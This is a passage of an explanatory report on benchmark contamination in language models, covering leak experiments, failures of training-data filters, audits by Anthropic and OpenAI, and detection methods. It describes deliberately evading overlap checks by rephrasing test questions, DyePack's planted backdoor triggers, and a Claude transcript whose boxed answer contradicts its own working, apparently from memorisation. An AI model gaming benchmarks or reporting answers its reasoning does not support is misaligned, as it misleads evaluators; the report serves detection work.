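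However, this result cannot show how well an audit works when it finds the inserted copies. Every item had leaked, including those labelled clean, yet the categories were exactly the same size for the contaminated model and the original one, which suggests that the sorting ignored the copies.

Jiang and colleagues also found that scores peaked at about ten copies and then declined, sometimes falling below the uncontaminated model's by 20 copies. Later experiments on larger models mostly found the opposite. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) pooled questions from seven benchmarks, held back 10,000 and inserted others into the training data between 4 and 144 times. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter. This is called the Chinchilla ratio, after the study that recommended it as the best use of a fixed computing budget.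 The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Parameters | Held-back questions | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 95.4 |

Four copies raised the smallest model's accuracy by 6 points and the largest model's by nearly 16. Bordt and colleagues infer that a single copy could raise the 774-million-parameter model's accuracy by up to 3 points.

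### Forgetting over long training

Most developers now train well beyond the Chinchilla ratio, which shrinks the effect of contamination. Bordt and colleagues found that 12 copies of each benchmark question gave the smallest model an 18-point advantage at twice the ratio, but no detectable advantage at 15 times. In another run, they inserted all the copies early and then trained on clean text. After five times the Chinchilla amount of varied clean text, even the questions with 144 copies had no advantage left. Part of the advantage persisted when the model instead trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens.

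The same pattern appeared in OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Training it on four copies of four benchmarks raised its accuracy by 17 points on average. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that increase had disappeared.

One cause of forgetting is weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks every parameter slightly at each training step. If the learning rate is γ and the decay setting is λ, each step multiplies the parameters by 1 − γλ. The direct contribution of an earlier update after T steps is therefore

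(1 − γ₁λ)(1 − γ₂λ) … (1 − γ_Tλ)

of its original size. With γ fixed at 0.0003 and λ at 0.1, about 1% remains after 153,000 steps. In Bordt and colleagues' small models, the advantage from leaked items faded even faster than this product.

The product depends only on the training settings, so they could calculate it for runs too large to repeat. They estimate that OLMo-7B had forgotten the first 40% of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. These are extrapolations, and the Llama figure assumes a decay setting of 0.1. An early update can still have a lasting indirect effect, because it changes the model that all later updates build on.

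In 2025, *Train Once, Answer All* repeated the contamination experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 210 billion tokens, about seven times the Chinchilla ratio. Four copies added about 1 point and 144 copies added 19, compared with 16 and 43 points for the model of similar size in the table. Wei and colleagues likewise found that the same number of copies left weaker traces in 500 billion tokens than in 100 billion, and that their larger model memorised items after fewer copies. Inserting all the copies in the last quarter of training also produced more memorisation than spreading them throughout.

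These experiments make large gains for Llama 65B more plausible. It was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 21 per parameter, which is close to the ratio at which a few copies have a large effect. The same overlap would probably inflate a small model's score less if that model were trained on 15 trillion tokens, so a threshold that predicts inflation for Llama 65B may flag mostly harmless matches for the small model.

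### Answers that the model has to write

Bordt and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which a model can answer correctly with only a slight preference for the right option. Writing out a memorised solution is harder. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on data that included up to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set. With ten copies or fewer, the models solved hardly any more problems than models trained without the test set. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to near the maximum.

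Training on 100 copies of the test set is unrealistic. The test set has about 1.4 million tokens, so the copies made up roughly 2% of the largest model's training data. The models' scores collapsed when the experimenters changed the numbers or the wording, which shows that they had memorised the solutions without learning the mathematics. Even one copy made the model assign a much higher probability to the correct solutions, although its score barely changed.

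Score inflation also depends on sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for lightly contaminated ones. One wrong token can prevent a model from reproducing the rest of a memorized solution, and a longer solution gives more chances for such an error.

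Translations are usually much shorter than maths solutions, and leaks can raise translation scores greatly. Kocyigit and Yildirim cite an insertion experiment on machine translation, *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* (2025), in which scores rose by about 30 BLEU points.

### What post-training changes

A leak may also teach the model something useful about the task, in which case part of the gain is real. To separate real gains from inflated ones, *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* also trains models on an equal amount of similar data from outside the test. Kocyigit and Yildirim instead gave their models a second, unleaked test of the same skill. After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models outscored the uncontaminated ones only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, they also led on the unleaked tests, though by less, so some of the advantage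 was a general improvement. In larger models, the part of the advantage specific to the leaked maths test grew with fine-tuning and shrank with reinforcement learning.

Other experiments found that fine-tuning can remove the advantage. In *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025), a study of models for programming tasks, large-scale fine-tuning eliminated the effect of leaked question-answer pairs. The effect remained visible with no fine-tuning, or with fewer than five passes over 500 examples. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the result depended on how many copies of the test a model had been trained on. Fine-tuning on MATH's official training set made the correct test solutions more probable for models trained on fewer than ten copies, and less probable for those trained on more. The heavily contaminated models got better at new problems while forgetting the solutions they had memorised.

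Singh and colleagues tested only models without post-training. Their thresholds may therefore be wrong for the chat and reasoning models whose scores developers publish, even when the pretraining data is the same.

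## How do test questions get past both kinds of filter?

A test question gets past both filters if it has lost the canary string and been reworded, because a canary filter searches for that string and an n-gram filter searches for matching wording. Such questions often enter the training data through indirect scraping, in which a crawler collects them from pages that quote, mirror or discuss a benchmark rather than from its official files.

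### From the official file to the training data

Either filter will remove a benchmark's official file that carries a canary notice. But if someone converts the file into a table with one row per question and uploads it elsewhere, the canary is lost, because the table has columns only for the question and the answer. An n-gram filter still matches every row. *Infini-gram mini* traced two leaks of this general kind to Hugging Face, a site where developers share datasets and models. A question from BIG-Bench Hard appeared in the change history of a file that used it as a worked example. Most of the GSM8K questions found in a January 2025 web crawl came from a dataset that copies them and adds deliberately faulty solutions, to test whether models can spot the errors. A model trained on that dataset would see the real questions without the correct answers.

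Next, a blogger quotes the bakery problem to illustrate the test. A canary filter misses the post unless the blogger also copied the notice. An n-gram filter catches it if one match is enough, but not if a large share of the document must match. *Infini-gram mini* found a question from GPQA, a graduate-level science test, in a blog post whose author had permission to publish it. A research paper had turned a question from OpenbookQA, a school science test, into a statement that a red-tailed hawk would most likely swoop down on a gecko. The statement gives away the answer and keeps 15 consecutive words of the question, enough for a 13-word match.

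Benchmark authors also sometimes take their questions from the web. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for secondary-school students, became a benchmark after its problems were posted on a maths website. SWE-bench, a coding test, draws on public records of software changes. The original pages have no canary because they existed before the benchmark did. An n-gram filter can find them if the benchmark's authors kept the wording.

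Researchers also publish models' answers. A response to the bakery problem might read "17 × 24 = 408, and 408 − 139 = 269, so 269 rolls are left." It shares only the words "rolls are left" with the question, so an n-gram check with any ordinary match length would miss it. A canary filter would catch it only if the researcher had added a canary to the response, as Anthropic now recommends. No filter on training data can help when a model with web access finds answers during the test, as Anthropic reported in March 2026 for BrowseComp, a test of web research.

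Synthetic data can get a question past both filters. Developers use language models to write new exercises and to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. A model that rewrites a page with the bakery problem on it may produce the version about two dozen rolls and leave out the canary. If the model was trained on the benchmark, it may also reproduce a question from memory. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports that CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 programming exercises written by an OpenAI model, contained rephrased copies of 21 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a test of short Python functions.

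The amount of synthetic text has grown enormously since then. *K2-Horizon* reports generating about 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining, and four of its six models trained on a mix of 22 trillion tokens. An n-gram filter is more useful before a model rewrites the source pages than after, because the pages still have the original wording. But filtering the source pages cannot remove test questions that the rewriting model recalls from its own training.

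### Verbatim test text on the open web

*Infini-gram mini* searched several large text collections for items from 24 benchmarks. It counts an item as dirty if at least 80% of its 50-character substrings occur in the collection. The table gives the percentage of dirty items for 12 of the benchmarks. The Pile and DCLM-baseline are public training sets with text up to 2020 and 2022, respectively, and the other two columns each cover a single web crawl.

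| Benchmark | Subject | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl | February 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Wikipedia passages | 2.8 | 40.1 | 2.7 | 33.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 1.4 | 32.6 | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| MMLU | Exams in 57 subjects | 13.2 | 27.7 | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| OpenbookQA | School science | 10.8 | 15.6 | 14.6 | 30.2 |
| MATH-500 | Contest maths | 0.6 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 7.8 |
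| MBPP | Short Python programs | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| GSM8K | School maths | 0.0 | 0.2 | 5.5 | 0.8 |
| AIME 2024 | Contest maths | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 3.3 |
| GPQA | Graduate science | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 2.0 |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| HellaSwag | Likeliest endings | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

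Seven of the 24 benchmarks had more than 10% of their items in DCLM-baseline, and four had none in any of the collections. Some of the zeros only reflect timing. AIME 2024 could not appear in a collection that ended in 2022, and Humanity's Last Exam came out in the same month as the first of the two crawls.

In the month between the two crawls, the dirty share of SQuAD rose from 2.7% to 33%, while that of GSM8K fell from 5.5% to 0.8%. A few pages can hold most of a benchmark's copies, as the dataset of faulty GSM8K solutions did, so the dirty share depends on whether the crawler visited those pages. A developer cannot assume that a new crawl is free of a benchmark's questions because an earlier one was.

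When a question appears on the web, its answer usually appears with it. *Infini-gram mini* used a language model to read one passage for each dirty item. In DCLM-baseline, 83% of the passages contained the question with its correct answer in the benchmark's own form, 2% expressed the answer in other words, and 11% had no answer. In the January crawl, the figures were 58%, 6% and 30%. Each passage was only about 850 characters long, so the model would have missed answers further down the page or on other pages. For SQuAD, the search covered only the passages that accompany the questions.

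Only 1% to 3% of the dirty items were false positives. One was the question "Where do you buy vegetables?", which also occurred in an unrelated dialogue. But at this strict threshold the search has to match every character, including capitals, so the low figures for MBPP and HumanEval show only that verbatim copies are rare. In a 4-gigabyte sample of The Stack, a collection of open-source code, Yang and colleagues found rephrased copies of 31 HumanEval problems, or 19% of the test.

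### What stayed in Claude Opus 4.5's training data

Anthropic has described in unusual detail how its filters failed. For Claude Opus 4.5, it removed documents with at least five exact question-answer pairs, a large 20-gram overlap with a test, or a canary string. When it found a canary, it sometimes dropped a whole collection of associated documents. Staff then searched the remaining data by hand for descriptions, questions and answers from the benchmarks Anthropic reports scores on. They found little contamination for many of these benchmarks, including Humanity's Last Exam.

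AIME was an exception. Rephrased questions, official solutions and model-written answers had all stayed in the data. This is unsurprising given the published rules. A page about one contest problem has one question-answer pair, not five, and has no canary unless its author added one. Changing one token in every 33 gets a copy past the 20-gram rule. A solution may barely repeat the question, and AIME's answer key contains only a whole number from 0 to 999 for each problem, which gives the filter almost nothing to match.

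Anthropic also blames differences in formatting. One AIME question in its report has formulas between dollar signs, as in the typesetting language LaTeX, and the longest stretch of text between two formulas is 16 words. If a web page has the same question without the dollar signs, the two versions probably share no run of 20 tokens. GPT-3's 13-word rule would still match the 16-word stretch.

Claude's response to this question suggested that it had memorised the answer. The problem is to choose a subset of the divisors of 2025 at random and find the probability that the least common multiple of its members is 2025. With the probability written as m/n in lowest terms, the answer is m + n. Since 2025 is 3⁴ × 5², it has 15 divisors and therefore 2¹⁵ = 32,768 subsets. Claude subtracted the subsets in which no member is divisible by 3⁴ and those in which none is divisible by 5², then added back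 the subsets that it had subtracted twice:

32,768 − 1,024 − 4,096 + 256 = 27,904

This is correct. The fraction 27,904/32,768 reduces to 109/128, so the answer is 109 + 128 = 237. But Claude then subtracted one more for the empty set, which the calculation had already excluded, and got 27,903/32,768. That fraction cannot be reduced, so it would have given an answer of 60,671. Claude's last line adds 27,903 and 32,768 but gives the boxed final answer as 237.

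A grader that checks only the final answer would give full marks. Anthropic interprets the jump as a sign of memorisation. One transcript cannot rule out that the model reached 237 by reasoning it did not write down, but the leaked AIME material that Anthropic found makes memorisation more likely. The 2025 contest took place in February, and the web data for Claude Opus 4.5 ran until May, so people had time to post solutions.

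### Scores after training on rephrased or translated tests

Yang and colleagues showed in 2023 how much training on rephrased test questions could raise a model's score. They had a strong language model rewrite the questions, then fine-tuned models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on the rewritten versions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for the 13-billion-parameter models.

| Benchmark | Before | After rephrased copies | After translated copies | After the exact test |
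|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.8 | 85.9 | 80.9 (Chinese) | 100 |
| HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 | 48.2 (the C language) | 100 |
| GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 | not tested | 100 |

These scores matched those of GPT-4, one of the strongest models of the time, which solved 67% of HumanEval. The MMLU models trained on the whole rephrased test 16 times, which is much more extreme than an accidental leak. The method also guaranteed that n-gram checks would miss the rephrased questions, because the rewriting model redid any version that an overlap check flagged. The experiment therefore shows that someone could cheat without detection, but not how much a few stray paraphrases would raise a model's score.

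Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026) used less test data in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*. They fine-tuned four models on English training questions mixed with Arabic translations of MMLU's test items. An n-gram filter built from the English test would match almost none of the Arabic text, yet the models did better on the original English test when all the translations were included.

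| Model | MMLU without translations (%) | MMLU with all translations (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 57.7 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.2 | 43.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 22.0 | 28.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.3 | 58.1 |

Some of this gain may have nothing to do with leaked answers. The translations were added to a fixed amount of English data, so the contaminated models also trained for longer. Gemma started below 25%, the score expected from guessing, so it may mostly have learned how to answer multiple-choice questions. Adding the same amount of Arabic text from outside the test would have made a better comparison. On XQuAD, a reading test that supplies the passage, two models improved steadily with more translations, but Mistral's score fell from 30 to 11 after training on all of them.

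### Matching by meaning

A developer can look for reworded copies by comparing embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists agree, with 1 as the maximum. The developer compares each test question with the training data and flags any training text whose similarity to the question exceeds a threshold.

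Yang and colleagues found that no single threshold worked well across subjects. A threshold of 0.8 suited abstract algebra but missed rephrased questions in sociology, while 0.4 flagged many unrelated algebra questions. An embedding model made for English also missed most Chinese translations.

They therefore used embeddings only to shortlist pairs and had GPT-4 judge whether each pair was the same question. They tested this on 100 rephrased pairs and 100 random pairs from each of three subjects, using the F1 score. Missed copies and false alarms both lower this score, which is 1 for a perfect detector. The judge scored 0.94 to 0.97 on English paraphrases and 0.95 to 0.99 on Chinese translations. But random pairs are easy to tell apart, so a harder test would include pairs such as the 17-tray and 19-tray problems, where even people may disagree about whether the questions are the same.

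Searching by meaning takes much more computing power than searching for words, but a large developer could do it. For the latest version of their study of Olmo 3, Spiesberger and colleagues embedded about 260 gigabytes of text in two days on eight high-end GPUs. Nearly all of that text was a 1% sample of the model's pretraining data. At that speed, embedding the full pretraining data would take about 200 days on eight GPUs, or two days on 800. The language model would then have to check the shortlist.

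### Duplicates in Olmo 3's training data

Spiesberger and colleagues searched that 1% sample and all of Olmo 3's post-training data for what they call semantic duplicates, training texts for which learning to solve the text is enough to solve a test item. They took the 0.1% of texts closest to each item, had a language model judge 100 of them from each of five datasets, and had a stronger model recheck the pairs it flagged. Every MBPP item had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site.

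They also ran published filters on the duplicates they had confirmed. GPT-4's 50-character rule removed the most, but only 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.3% of the MBPP duplicates. Anthropic's full set of filters removed 0.8% and 0.04%. All the methods together removed 11% and 0.6%. The Olmo developers had already filtered this data, so the easiest copies to catch were probably gone. The same filters might do better on raw web text.

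Most of the duplicates were not rewordings of the test item. Spiesberger and colleagues had a language model sort 1,150 pairs for CodeForces and 1,200 for MBPP by how the two texts in each pair were related.

| Relation to the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Paraphrase in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| Same task in another programming language | 0.3% | 7.9% |
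| Same task in another human language | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| Opposite task with the same logic | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| More general task that includes the test item | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| Different problem with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Only the top four rows show copies in the ordinary sense. They make up 27% of the CodeForces pairs and 30% of the MBPP pairs. The headline rates of 76% and 100% therefore depend on a broad definition.

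They also depend on the judge's errors. On 190 human-labelled pairs, the judge missed 30% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was more general than the test item, and wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. It may also overlook mistakes in the training text. For an MBPP item on the volume of a sphere, it accepted a function that gives the wrong volume. The function is in a C-like language and computes 4/3 as 1 because both numbers are integers.

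As with NVIDIA's filter, the effect of false alarms depends on how rare real matches are. About 40% of the shortlisted MBPP pairs were duplicates. In 1,000 such pairs, a judge that wrongly accepted 5% of the non-duplicates would raise 30 false alarms alongside 400 real duplicates. For CodeForces, the judge had up to 234,000 pairs to read (468 problems, five datasets and 100 texts from each), and 1,150 passed both checks, or about five in 1,000. A judge that wrongly accepted 1% of the others would raise about two false alarms for every real duplicate.

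Rechecking the flagged pairs must have removed many such errors. But the human labels for CodeForces cover only 23 pairs of each type, too few to rule out a small false-alarm rate, and each problem had hundreds of chances to be falsely flagged. The 76% is therefore less certain than the figure for MBPP. If the search considers only the closest text for each problem, the rates are 28% for CodeForces and 90% for MBPP. The study also missed some matches because it left out 99% of the pretraining data.

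The same search found exact copies that the developers had missed. At least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which Olmo 3's developers report a score, was in the model's reinforcement learning data. The model's score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% during that stage of training. The developers have since corrected the data. An earlier version of *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026), released under a different title, put the share of copied puzzles at 70%.

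### When a similar problem is ordinary practice

The following four training texts are progressively less like the bakery problem. The first is the version about two dozen rolls. The second has 19 trays instead of 17. The third asks how many seats are free in a cinema with 12 rows of 31 seats after 95 people sit down. The fourth is a lesson on multiplying two-digit numbers. Almost everyone would call the first contamination and the fourth ordinary teaching, but there is no obvious place to draw the line between them.

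Yang and colleagues found this problem in GSM8K. A test question about the ages of Emil, his father and his brother is nearly identical to one in the official training set, with different names and numbers. They suspect that a model trained on such questions memorises a solution pattern that fails on less familiar problems, but they leave open whether this is contamination. It could be called practice instead, because GSM8K's training set was published for developers to use, and pupils also learn by solving the same kind of problem with different numbers.

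Spiesberger and colleagues use a broader definition, counting as a match any problem whose solution is enough to solve the test item. In one of their examples, the MBPP task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and the number of 1s in any stretch of a binary string, and the training data contained a standard exercise on finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. The same algorithm solves both once the programmer thinks of counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1. That idea is most of what the MBPP task tests, and the exercise does not include it, so this match looks more like practice than contamination.

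Contamination can be defined more clearly by where a text came from. Under Angulo and colleagues' privacy rule, a paraphrase counts as contamination, but an exercise written independently does not. The earlier version of the Olmo 3 study acknowledges that duplicates can arise independently. CodeAlpaca's version of one HumanEval problem, for example, is to sum the numbers from 1 to n, an early exercise in many programming courses. But a developer who finds such a text in a web crawl can rarely tell whether its author had seen the benchmark.

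Another approach is to measure what a model learns from the similar problems. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of a benchmark, then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. They did this for MBPP, with HumanEval as the related benchmark, and for MuSR, with True Detective. MuSR is a set of murder mysteries in which the model has to choose between two suspects, and True Detective is another set of mysteries. The table shows the percentages of correct answers.

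| Fine-tuning data | MuSR, trained half | MuSR, other half | True Detective | MBPP, trained half | MBPP, other half | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| Semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | – | 68.6 | 25.1 | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

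Training on semantic duplicates of half of MuSR raised the model's score on the other half by 22 points. The model did equally well on both halves, so it must have learned how this kind of story works and not just the individual answers. Training on texts about similar subjects did not help. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalization, meaning that the improvement extends to the rest of the benchmark but not to related benchmarks. The evidence that it does not extend to related benchmarks is weak, because the model scored near chance on True Detective both before and after training.

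The MBPP results look more like ordinary learning. Exact copies mostly improved scores on the half the model had trained on. Semantic duplicates raised scores on both halves, and raised the HumanEval score by almost 12 points. These duplicates were new solutions with a comment explaining each line, so they resembled worked examples. On ZebraLogic, duplicates barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered scores on both halves by more than eight points.

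In a further experiment with a more realistic share of duplicates, the researchers replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with duplicates of 125 MuSR stories, four for each story. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 stories than models trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the model trained without duplicates got worse between the fifth and tenth passes. The summary of the earlier version had put the gain for the three models at 13 to 19 points.

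The rate of four duplicates per 10,000 examples comes from MBPP, whose tasks are so simple that people constantly write versions of them. The search of Olmo 3's data found no duplicates of MuSR and far fewer duplicates of CodeForces problems than of MBPP tasks. The experiment's estimate is therefore fair for beginners' exercises but probably too high for more unusual tests.

Whether this kind of practice distorts a score depends on what the reader wants to know. If a company needs a model to write short Python functions, training on thousands of similar functions prepares it for the job. The MBPP score is still a fair guide, as long as the training data covers the test's tasks no better than it covers the company's own. The same score would mislead someone who took it as evidence that the model can devise an algorithm that wasn't in its training data. Spiesberger and colleagues accept that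 models may be useful even if most of their generalization is shallow, because developers can add every common task to the training data.

One recommendation is to publish a model's score on a related benchmark next to its score on the main one. If only the main score improves, the model has probably learned that particular test. The comparison works only if the model scores well above chance on the related benchmark and the developer has not trained on duplicates of that benchmark's questions too.

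## What can outsiders show without the training data?

Spiesberger and colleagues could search for duplicates because the developers of Olmo 3 publish its training data. Most developers of leading models keep theirs private, so outsiders have to infer contamination from how a model behaves. They have five main methods.

| Method | What the tester does | Access needed | Known false-positive rate |
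|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Prompts the model for test material | Text output | No |
| Order test | Compares the published order of the items with shuffled orders | Probabilities for a supplied text | Yes, if the published order is arbitrary |
| Planted marks | Looks for habits that only a marked test could have taught | Text output or next-token predictions, depending on the mark | Yes |
| Membership inference | Checks whether the test text is unusually probable | Probabilities for a supplied text | Only after calibration on similar unseen text |
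| Twin benchmark | Compares scores on the original test and on a new or altered version | Text output | For chance, but not for differences in difficulty |

The false-positive rate is the share of uncontaminated models that a test would flag. None of these methods guarantees how many contaminated models it will catch.

### Asking models to recall coding problems

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. For each problem, the model receives a description of a bug and the code from before the fix. It succeeds if its fix passes hidden tests. The original programmer's fix, known as the gold patch, is public.

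OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests require a parameter that the description does not explicitly request. GPT-5.2 named the parameter in its written reasoning and recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

In its February 2026 audit, OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the description, the gold patch and the tests, and allowed it 15 turns to draw out details, adjusting its approach as it went. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information the reply contained. A second judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in the strongest cases, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

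OpenAI concludes that all three models had trained on some of the problems and solutions. Its published examples are not equally convincing:

- **Gemini 3 Flash** received only a problem's ID, which consists of a project name and a number. It described the fault, which let usernames end in a line break, and gave the corrected code with its line numbers. Nothing in the ID suggests usernames, so the model must have learned this somewhere. The number comes from the project's public records, so the source could be those records or the benchmark.
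- **GPT-5.2** received the ID and part of the description, about a missing username. It produced the two lines of the gold patch, including a check for a missing password that the prompt had not mentioned. OpenAI calls this the exact patch, but the model put the lines too early in the function. A good programmer might also have thought of checking the password.
- **Claude Opus 4.5** quoted a comment and four lines of code word for word. But the gold patch deletes those lines, so they were already in the project's public code, and the model receives that code during the test anyway. The quotation shows that Claude had trained on the project, not that it had seen the repair.

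OpenAI published examples from the audit but no false-positive rate. It could measure one by asking the models the same questions about problems written after their training ended. The nearest comparison is SWE-bench Pro, a newer test, where the same procedure found fewer and milder cases and no model reproduced a complete gold patch, so the procedure does not always find strong contamination. A model's failure to recall benchmark material proves little, for the same reasons as a failure to recite a canary string.

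The audit also found faults in the hidden tests. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description left out, and another 5.1% had other faults.

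These faults can lower the score of an uncontaminated model, but they also make contamination easier to notice. One test requires a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentions. A model trained on the original repair can reproduce the name, while other models would have to guess it.

### Does the model prefer the published order?

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a statistical test for contamination based on the order of problems in a benchmark file. If the file lists a problem about a bakery and then one about cinema seats, a model trained on the file may learn that the cinema problem follows the bakery problem. A model that wasn't trained on the file has no basis for predicting that order.

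The tester joins the items into one long text in their published order and records the probability that the model assigns to it. The tester then shuffles the items m times and counts the shuffles, k, that the model finds more probable. The p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (m + 1).

If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than each of 99 random shuffles, p is 0.01. When the published order is arbitrary and the model never saw it, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 1 in 100 chance of coming first. Calculating this false-positive rate requires no further assumptions about the model or its training data.

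This version cannot give a p-value below 1/(m + 1), so strong evidence requires a very large number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also divide the items into groups, such as 50 groups of 20. In each group, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled orders from that of the published order, then test whether the mean difference is above zero. This makes the guarantee approximate, but the p-values can be far smaller.

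They tried this on a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose 20 billion training tokens included ten test sets, most with about 1,000 items. The three test sets that appeared once gave p-values between 0.16 and 0.48, so the method missed them. All seven that appeared ten or more times gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁰. In further runs, detection became reliable at about four copies.

Oren and colleagues then ran 31 tests on four public models and found little evidence of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on ARC-Easy, a school science test. If the models were clean, 31 tests would produce at least one p-value that low about 3% of the time. Oren and colleagues treat the result as borderline.

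The guarantee fails if the published order is not arbitrary, for example because the items are numbered or related questions are grouped together. As a check, Oren and colleagues tested BioMedLM, a model trained only on medical papers, and found no significant preference for the published orders. For MMLU, they dropped 14 of the 57 subject files because they suspected their order was not arbitrary. Benchmark authors can avoid the problem by shuffling the items before release and saying so.

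The method detects a benchmark file that entered the training data with its items in their original order. As Braun points out, it cannot detect paraphrases or items that entered separately. It therefore misses most indirect scraping, such as the scraping of a blog post that quotes only the bakery problem.

### Watermarks in the questions

Two methods from 2025 mark the test items themselves, so the mark can survive when someone copies a question without the canary notice. The tester can also calculate the false-positive rate for both methods.

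*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which a language model rewords every benchmark question before release. For each token the model writes, a secret key and the previous two tokens determine a random half of the vocabulary, called the green list, and the method makes tokens on that list more likely. The reworded question reads normally but contains more green tokens than chance would produce.

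To test a model, the benchmark's author runs the questions through it and records the token it predicts as most likely at each point. An uncontaminated model should predict green tokens about half the time. A model trained on the questions should predict them more often, because it has learned some of the questions' bias toward green tokens. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) gives the example of 65 green tokens out of 100, which chance would produce once or twice in 1,000 trials.

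Sander and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on 10 billion tokens, replacing a few training steps with steps on three watermarked benchmarks. The table shows the rise in each benchmark's score, in percentage points, and the p-value of the watermark test.

| Steps on the benchmarks | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU (5,000 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.13 |
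| 4 | +4.3, p = 0.001 | +3.1, p = 0.06 | +5.1, p = 0.000002 |
| 8 | +9.5, p = 0.000003 | +9.9, p = 0.00003 | +10.2, p < 10⁻¹² |
| 16 | +18.2, p < 10⁻¹² | +24.9, p < 10⁻¹² | +23.5, p < 10⁻¹² |

The evidence of contamination was stronger where the score had risen more, which makes the test more useful than one that only detects exposure. The strength of the evidence also depends on the size of the benchmark. After 16 steps, only 53% of the model's predictions on ARC-Easy were green, but across 47,000 predictions that small excess is overwhelming evidence.

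Sander and colleagues mistakenly describe the p-value as an upper bound on the probability that the model is clean. That probability also depends on how common contamination is, which matters here as much as it did for NVIDIA's filter. If one model in 100 is contaminated and the test catches every one, a cut-off of 0.001 still flags about one clean model for every ten contaminated ones. The same caution applies to the order test.

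The watermark test works best when the suspect model and the rewording model divide text into the same tokens. It also needs questions that can be worded in many ways, which is a problem for maths and code. One reworded physics question lost the information needed to answer it. *STAMP Your Content* (2025), which introduces a rival method, compared the two methods using a watermark half as strong as the one used for the models in the table. With four repetitions, the watermark test missed the contamination that the rival method detected.

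### False answers as marks

*DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) marks a benchmark with fake items. Each contains one of several trigger phrases, such as a suggestion to trust your intuition. For each phrase, the answer key always gives the same randomly chosen option. A model that trained on the file learns to pick that option when it sees the phrase, whatever the question. The method is named after the dye packs that banks hide among banknotes to mark stolen money.

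The tester finds the model's most common answer for each trigger and counts how many triggers match their assigned options. With B triggers and K options, the number of matches for a clean model follows a binomial distribution:

P(at least τ matches) = Σ C(B, i) (1/K)ⁱ (1 − 1/K)ᴮ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = τ to B.

Here C(B, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the B triggers. With eight triggers and ten options, the probability of at least seven matches is 8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸, or about 7 in 10 million.

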